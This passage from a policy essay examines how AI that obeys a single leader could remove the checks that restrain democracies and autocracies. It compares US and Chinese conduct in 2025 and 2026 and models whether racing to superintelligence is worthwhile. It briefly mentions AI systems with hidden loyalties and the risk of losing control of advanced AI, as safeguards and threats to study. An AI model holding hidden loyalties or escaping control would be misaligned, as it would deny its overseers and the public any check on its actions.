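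Voters' moral objections would then have to provide most of the restraint on a leader, and voters can object only to what they know about. Colonial officials hid massacres for this reason. A law requiring the government to publish, after a short delay, what its autonomous weapons have done might restrain a democracy more than a war tax would.

There are better ideas for keeping the leader dependent on a large coalition. Davidson argues that governments must not replace officials with AI that obeys every instruction. Military and government AI could refuse clearly illegal orders, as human soldiers and officials should. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no small group has sole access to the most powerful ones. A legislature and courts with capable AI of their own could come closer to keeping up with the executive when examining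 its actions.

A government would have to adopt these measures before it had replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI. After that, the leader would have the most to lose from accepting the limits, and there may be nobody who can force the leader to do so.

Sharing AI's wealth is a less dependable safeguard. If every citizen received a generous payment from automated industry, fewer people would be poor, but they would rely on a government that didn't need them. Von Knebel points to the Gulf monarchies, which provide citizens with services but little power, and suggests that such autocracies could be unusually stable. Shared payments could also make conquest more popular. If a fund paid every citizen an equal share of foreign mineral income, voters would gain directly whenever their government seized another mine, though each share would be small unless the spoils were very large.

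Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, they would protect democracy at home but do little to protect people in other countries. An AI army that refused to arrest the opposition out of loyalty to the constitution would still invade another country if the legislature voted for it.

### Generals and party elites

Autocrats also depend on people whom AI could replace. A dictator needs generals who will not overthrow him, police who will obey, and officials who will tell him what is happening. Von Knebel expects AI to help with all three. Automated forces make coups less likely, and systems that process enormous amounts of information could reduce the planning failures that weakened the Soviet Union.

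According to selectorate theory, reducing the number of supporters a dictator depends on should matter less to outsiders than doing the same to a democratic leader. A dictator with ten supporters would already go to war for spoils of 20, so reducing the ten to one changes who gets the money more than whether he attacks.

Research on autocracies suggests that losing such restraints could matter a good deal. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks found that autocracies in which civilian elites could punish the leader were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies were, while personal dictatorships and military regimes were more likely to. Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him in 1964 because the KGB cooperated with them. If an AI loyal to Khrushchev had run the security services, they could not have removed him. AI could therefore turn a fairly cautious party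 regime into a personal dictatorship, and other countries would lose the protection they had when senior party members could restrain the leader.

Democracies and autocracies could both end up with one person in command of an obedient army. A state's original regime type would then be a poor predictor of how it treated outsiders. Their treatment would depend mainly on that person's character, as the treatment of the people of the Congo depended on Leopold II's.

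A democracy probably has a better chance than an autocracy of stopping this in time. Journalists can report that the army is buying robots loyal to the president, opposition parties can campaign against it, and courts can rule on it. In an autocracy, party leaders and generals have a stronger personal motive to object, since a ruler who no longer needs them may imprison or kill them. But they would have to organise in secret against a ruler who may already be using AI to watch them.

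## The United States and China as possible winners

The United States and China are the two states most likely to gain a decisive AI advantage. The average behaviour of democracies and autocracies is only a starting point for judging how either country would use it, because states with similar institutions can behave very differently.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how well states treat weak outsiders, democracies average 60 and autocracies 50. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of states within 20 points of their group's average. A randomly chosen democracy would then score higher than a randomly chosen autocracy about 64 per cent of the time. Regime type would predict the higher scorer better than a coin toss, but specific facts about the two countries could easily outweigh it.

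### Which autocracies start conflicts

Jessica Weeks's article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her 2014 book classify autocracies by whether other regime members can remove the leader and whether the leader is a civilian or a military officer.

| Type | Leader | Who can remove the leader | Starts disputes, compared with democracies | Loses wars, compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
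| Machine | Civilian | Civilian officials | About as often | About as often |
| Junta | Officer | Other officers | More often | No clear difference |
| Boss | Civilian | Nobody in the regime | More often | More often |
| Strongman | Officer | Nobody in the regime | More often | More often |

The Soviet Union was a machine regime under Khrushchev and a boss regime under Stalin. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was also a boss regime, and Argentina had a junta when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

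Weeks gives two reasons why leaders whom nobody can remove are more aggressive. First, they have less to fear from failure. In her data, they were far more likely than other leaders to stay in office after a defeat. Second, their regimes tend to bring people to power who are personally more willing to use force. A decisive advantage would make the first reason irrelevant. The second would still matter, so a boss might remain more dangerous than the head of a machine even if neither could lose.

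In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Weeks's book, Dan Reiter notes that Weeks generally classifies China since 1976 as a machine, which suggests that it is unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Alexander Downes objects that civilian leaders do not always control their armies. He argues that officers who can threaten the leader, or act without permission, can make a civilian regime much more aggressive, as in imperial Japan. Alex Weisiger suggests that communist ideology, which many machines shared, might explain their behaviour better than their institutions do.

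The finding about military rule has a similar problem. Officers often take power in countries that already face threats to their territory, so those threats, rather than military rule itself, may explain why their regimes fight more.

### Is China still a machine?

Weeks's classification describes the system that China's leaders built after Mao died in 1976. They shared power, set retirement ages and replaced the top leader on a regular schedule. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, has undone much of this. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022.

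Susan Shirk argues in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that Xi is returning China to personal dictatorship. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023), he has removed potential rivals, promoted people for their loyalty and replaced consensus decision-making with a "Xi-in-command" model. The Fletcher Forum's *The Personalist Republic of China* likewise describes a regime in which loyalty to Xi matters more than the party's rules.

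An article on Good Authority, a political science site, concluded that Xi had "not quite" become a strongman. That conclusion has become harder to defend. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. By January 2026, purges had reached five of them, leaving only Xi and the officer in charge of military discipline.

China now looks closer to a boss regime than to a machine. Weeks's test is whether insiders could punish the leader, and that would be difficult for officials who owe Xi their jobs and have watched him remove so many others. The purges don't prove that Xi is safe from his colleagues, since a leader might also purge generals because he fears them.

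*Fewer Checks, More Balancing*, published by The Strategy Bridge in 2018, concludes that this change raises the risk of a miscalculated war. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also warns that Xi could become more willing to take risks abroad. The record so far only partly supports these claims. China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam under a regime Weeks would call a machine. Under Xi, Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in 2020, but China has not fought a war.

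### A less democratic United States

The American government has changed too. *Democracy Report 2026*, the latest annual report from V-Dem, classifies the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in more than 50 years (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026). Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections but have weaker checks on the government. China is a closed autocracy and has one of the lowest scores in the world.

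On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, the American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, its lowest since 1965 and below that of every other G7 member. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, lowered its score for the United States by only 3 points in 2025, to 81 out of 100. The Polity project was harsher, and in January 2025 placed the country "at the cusp of autocracy".

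V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the president fell the most, losing a third of its value in one year. Its measures of elections stayed stable. V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, told the V-Dem Institute that the midterm elections of November 2026 would be a critical test of whether they would stay that way.

Whether this decline matters to outsiders depends on what shapes a democracy's foreign policy. Selectorate theory implies that foreign policy should change little, because the president still needs about as many voters as before to stay in power. But Goldsmith and He argued that limits on the executive explained most of the restraint democratic empires showed toward departing colonies. If they are right, the United States has lost some of the restraint that protects outsiders, even though its elections still work.

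The United States is still far more democratic than China. An American president can lose an election, and opponents can campaign against him without going to prison. But people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy should say which American institutions they are relying on, and how confident they are that those institutions will last until the AI race is over.

### How much depends on the leader

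In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so a consistent shift in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken found large effects on growth in autocracies but much smaller ones in democracies.

Leaders seem to affect foreign policy as well as economic growth. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam found in 2014 that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts. Xi fits this description, because he was a uniformed secretary to a defence minister from 1979 to 1982. But most leaders with that background have not started wars, so it predicts his conduct about as weakly as China's regime type does.

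Some specialists doubt that Xi has changed China's foreign policy much. 9DASHLINE's *Xi, the state, and war* argues that another leader would have followed roughly the same course, because it mainly responds to events China's leaders cannot control. The Asan Forum's *The Case of Xi Jinping* traces Xi's aims to party priorities of the late 1970s. If these specialists are right, his departure would probably not make China much safer. But if Xi's personal power is the main danger, a successor who had to share power might be more cautious.

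The American record since 2025 suggests that a leader can matter in a democracy too. Joe Biden and Donald Trump governed under the same constitution, but only Trump demanded Greenland. His term ends in January 2029, and Xi was born in 1953, so both may have left office by the time someone gains a decisive advantage.

### American conduct in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In February 2026 it joined Israel in a much larger war, in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government said it had to weaken Iran's missile forces and keep the country from getting a nuclear weapon. The Week's *Strategic success or failure?* (2026) describes crippling Iranian losses but notes that the regime survived and hit back.

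The US-Iran war lasted 110 days, according to The Irish Times' *What's in the US-Iran deal?* (2026). Under an initial agreement in June, Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. In return, the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could immediately sell its oil freely. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes the waiver as a major concession. Iran was far weaker than the United States but could still disrupt the world's oil supply. A state with a decisive advantage would not have to worry about such a threat.

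In Venezuela the United States met much less resistance. From September 2025 it attacked boats that it said were carrying drugs, and had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration called this a law enforcement operation, but Trump also said the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time and American companies would rebuild its oil industry.

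Trump then worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of the opposition, whose candidate had probably won the 2024 election. This is close to what selectorate theory predicts when a democracy wants a compliant government. Some senators tried to require Congress's approval for further military action in Venezuela, but the Senate narrowly blocked them.

Greenland is a better test of how the United States treats democracies. Trump repeatedly threatened to annex the island, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and justified this as a matter of "national security" (Sutherland 2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*). For a time, he refused to rule out force. In January 2026 he threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs over the island, but soon withdrew the threat.

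In September, the three governments signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (White House, 2026), which formally amends an older defence agreement. According to *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026), its main terms allow new American military facilities at two sites and give the United States a say over sensitive foreign investments. Denmark keeps sovereignty, but an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO. The agreement has no expiry date, and no party can change it alone. Denmark's parliament ratified it unanimously in November, hoping to end the standoff, according to *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict* (Jacobsen and Little, 2026).

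The democratic peace held, and Greenland avoided annexation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in January 2026, only 4 per cent of Americans thought taking the island by force was a good idea, which suggests that voters' reluctance to attack a democracy is real. But Denmark negotiated under threat, and what it gave up would not appear in data on wars. CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.* quotes Trump's claim that the security deal gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland".

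Trump also used tariffs to coerce allies and rivals. In April 2025 he declared the trade deficit a national emergency and imposed tariffs on nearly every country. In July he announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazil, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him despite the tariff.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorise these tariffs. The ruling shows that courts can still restrain how a president treats foreigners, but American importers and states brought the cases because the tariffs harmed them. A foreign country harmed by a policy that did not also hurt Americans would have no such help. After the ruling, Trump quickly imposed new tariffs under a different law.

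### Chinese conduct in the same period

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and its government says the method of unification is an internal matter. Taiwan has its own army and elected government, so its people count as outsiders in this report. In December 2025 Chinese forces surrounded the island for two days of live-fire exercises and practised blockading its ports. China's army called the exercises a warning to separatists and to foreign powers that interfere.

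China also punished Japan for its position on Taiwan. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on the island could justify a Japanese military response. China said that she had interfered in its internal affairs. It told its citizens not to visit Japan, stopped imports of Japanese seafood, and in January 2026 restricted exports of goods that Japan could use for military purposes. Like the American tariff on Brazil, these measures were meant to punish a democracy for a political decision.

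In the South China Sea, Chinese ships have rammed Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them. In August 2025, two Chinese ships collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal. China says it is protecting its sovereignty. It rejects a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea.

China's strongest economic weapon is its control of rare earths, metals that are needed for motors, electronics and weapons. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced his tariffs, it restricted exports of seven rare earths. In October it announced rules that would have covered foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. It cited national security. China suspended the October rules for a year after Trump and Xi met at the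 end of that month. The United States had for years used similar rules to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

### Power and willingness

The United States used much more violence against other states in these two years than China did. That does not establish that the United States is more willing to do so, because it could reach more countries and had less to fear from most of them. Suppose one state could safely attack 50 countries and attacks 5, while another could safely attack only 5 and attacks 1. The first attacks five times as many countries, but only 10% of those it could safely attack, compared with 20% for the second.

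Taiwan is a poor test of China's restraint because the United States might defend it. China's treatment of weaker neighbours without American protection is a better test. M. Taylor Fravel found in 2005 that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, and had usually accepted less than half of the contested land. This is good evidence that China does not take everything it can from weak states.

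Fravel's explanation is less reassuring. He argues that China compromised when its leaders faced unrest at home, because they wanted their neighbours' help controlling border regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang. If AI let the party suppress any revolt without their help, the party would have less reason to compromise. China has also been less willing to compromise at sea, and has built villages on land claimed by Bhutan, one of its weakest neighbours.

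### The arguments for an American winner

Condoleezza Rice, US secretary of state from 2005 to 2009, argues that open societies are better at correcting their mistakes. The United States has sometimes done this even when the victims were foreigners. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and tortured some of them. Journalists revealed the prisons in 2005, and Barack Obama banned the torture methods when he took office in 2009. In China, no newspaper could have published such a story, and no opposition party could have taken office and changed the policy. But the correction took about seven years, and a state with a decisive advantage could do irreversible harm in much less time.

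An essay published by the Bulgarian news site Fakti presents China's rise as a challenge to arguments like Rice's. It says that Xi has identified many of China's weaknesses and worked to repair them, and it cites China's success in resisting American tariffs. This is evidence that a closed system can correct mistakes that weaken the state. But harming foreigners may not weaken the state, so its leaders might see nothing to correct.

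In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (April 2025), Tomás B. challenged readers of the online forum LessWrong to defend the assumption that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Erich Grunewald, who gave one of the most popular answers, expects the world to learn less about accidents and reckless decisions in China because the state controls the media there. He also thinks American courts, voters and journalists are more likely to stop someone from using AI to seize power.

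Jackson Wagner added that China has far fewer people working on the dangers of superintelligence. Mitchell Porter replied by citing a 2024 report that counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. This dispute is mainly about which country is more likely to lose control of its AI, but a country could be careful to keep control and still mistreat its neighbours.

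In another reply, a commenter called robo wrote that many American intellectuals reject the slogan "America First", while people he had met in China were confused about what other policy a country could have. If that were typical, an American government would have more citizens urging it to treat foreigners well than a Chinese one would. But this is one person's impression, and Americans have twice elected a president who campaigned on that slogan.

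The best objections in the discussion concern what happens after the race. A commenter called sanyer thought American checks and balances would not survive superintelligence, a view similar to that of the writers who expect it to end democracy by default. Porter suggested that AI would make human political systems so insignificant that culture and individual psychology might matter more. Another commenter thought America's main advantage was that Trump would leave office within four years. On all three views, the case for the United States depends on its institutions surviving the technology.

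### Imagining a Chinese-led future

Writers who examined a Chinese victory in more detail in 2026 reached different conclusions. Some expect life under a dominant China to be materially comfortable, and possibly freer than life in China today, because a party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to punish critics. But dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control just because they were secure. These writers also fear that a single ruling party would stop the moral progress that comes from open disagreement. They cite Taiwan as evidence that the party, not Chinese culture, is the problem.

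Others think the party's obsession with power could be useful, because a government that cannot tolerate a rival may watch its AI companies more closely and act sooner if an AI starts to escape control. They also doubt that an American winner would share its wealth, because the United States tolerates great inequality now. Both points are plausible, but neither is evidence that China would respect other countries' independence.

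China's government promised in a 2019 defence white paper never to seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned against letting AI become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation to govern it.

Such promises are easy to make while China is the weaker power, and it has broken at least one. Standing beside Obama in 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but within three years it had put missiles on them. In 2010 its foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, told a meeting of Asian governments that "China is a big country and other countries are small countries".

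Chinese scholars have also written about how a dominant state should behave. Zhao Tingyang bases his ideal on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", an ancient concept of a world order that treats no one as an outsider. The political scientist William Callahan replied in 2008 that such an order could become a new hegemony, with China deciding what harmony requires. Including people in an order protects them only if they have some say in it. Colonial subjects of Britain and France, for example, lived inside empires that they had little say in governing.

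Yan Xuetong, another Chinese scholar, argues in *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019) that the quality of a country's leaders explains its international success better than its political system does. He distinguishes "humane authority", which keeps its promises and follows the rules it sets, from hegemony, which applies those rules selectively. By this standard, the United States and China acted as hegemons at best in 2025 and 2026. Yan's theory also includes no mechanism to prevent a harsh leader from taking over from a humane one.

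### Calculating whether to race

Even if a Chinese winner would probably be worse, racing to prevent one could be a mistake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese dominance.

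Suppose that building a superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, while holding back carries a 20 per cent risk of Chinese dominance and no risk of extinction. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will build. If it considers dominance only 40 per cent as bad, and extinction counts as a loss of 100, holding back has an expected loss of 8 and building has an expected loss of 10, so it will hold back. The decision therefore depends heavily on how badly a Chinese winner would behave.

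An American winner might also behave badly, so the relevant quantity is *D*, the difference in expected harm between the two winners. In the terms used earlier, the value of racing is

*q* × *D* − *r* × *L*.

The table shows this calculation for two sets of invented numbers. Both sets use a loss (*L*) of 100 for catastrophe, 50 for harsh domination of the rest of the world, and 0 for a winner who does not dominate.

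| | Optimistic about racing | Pessimistic about racing |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance that the United States wins instead of China (*q*) | 30 points | 10 points |
| Chance that a Chinese winner dominates harshly | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that an American winner dominates harshly | 20% | 30% |
| Difference in expected harm (*D*) | 20 | 5 |
| Added chance of catastrophe (*r*) | 2 points | 5 points |
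| Value of racing | 6 − 2 = +4 | 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 |

Reasonable people could hold either set of beliefs. Research on regimes mainly helps estimate the two chances of harsh domination. In the optimistic case, different estimates of these chances could change whether racing is worthwhile. If *D* were 5 instead of 20, the value of racing would be 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. In the pessimistic case, no estimates of these chances would make racing worthwhile. Even if a Chinese winner were certain to dominate harshly and an American winner were certain not to, *D* would be 50 and racing would only break even.

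*D* also varies by country. Taiwan has far more to fear from a Chinese winner than from an American one, while Iran's government has good reason to fear an American winner more. Americans would count their own safety and freedom as well, so a race could be worthwhile for them but harmful to most outsiders.

The calculation also assumes that some state will win. Suppose that, in the optimistic case, 10 of the 30 percentage points come from futures in which no state would have gained a decisive advantage. Racing still gains 20 × 20% = 4 by replacing Chinese winners with American ones. But an American winner has an expected harm of 10, so replacing futures that had no winner with American wins loses 10 × 10% = 1. After also subtracting 2 for catastrophe, racing is worth 1 instead of 4.

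Katzke and Futerman argue that both governments should prefer a world in which neither builds superintelligence. In their example, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each therefore does best by matching the other. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

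This conclusion holds only if neither government wants dominance very much. If winning alone were worth 12 to the United States instead of 2, it would race even if it were certain China would hold back. China would then have to race too, whatever it thought of superintelligence. The more an American government wants the lasting superiority Amodei described in 2024, the harder it will be to persuade China that an agreement would hold.
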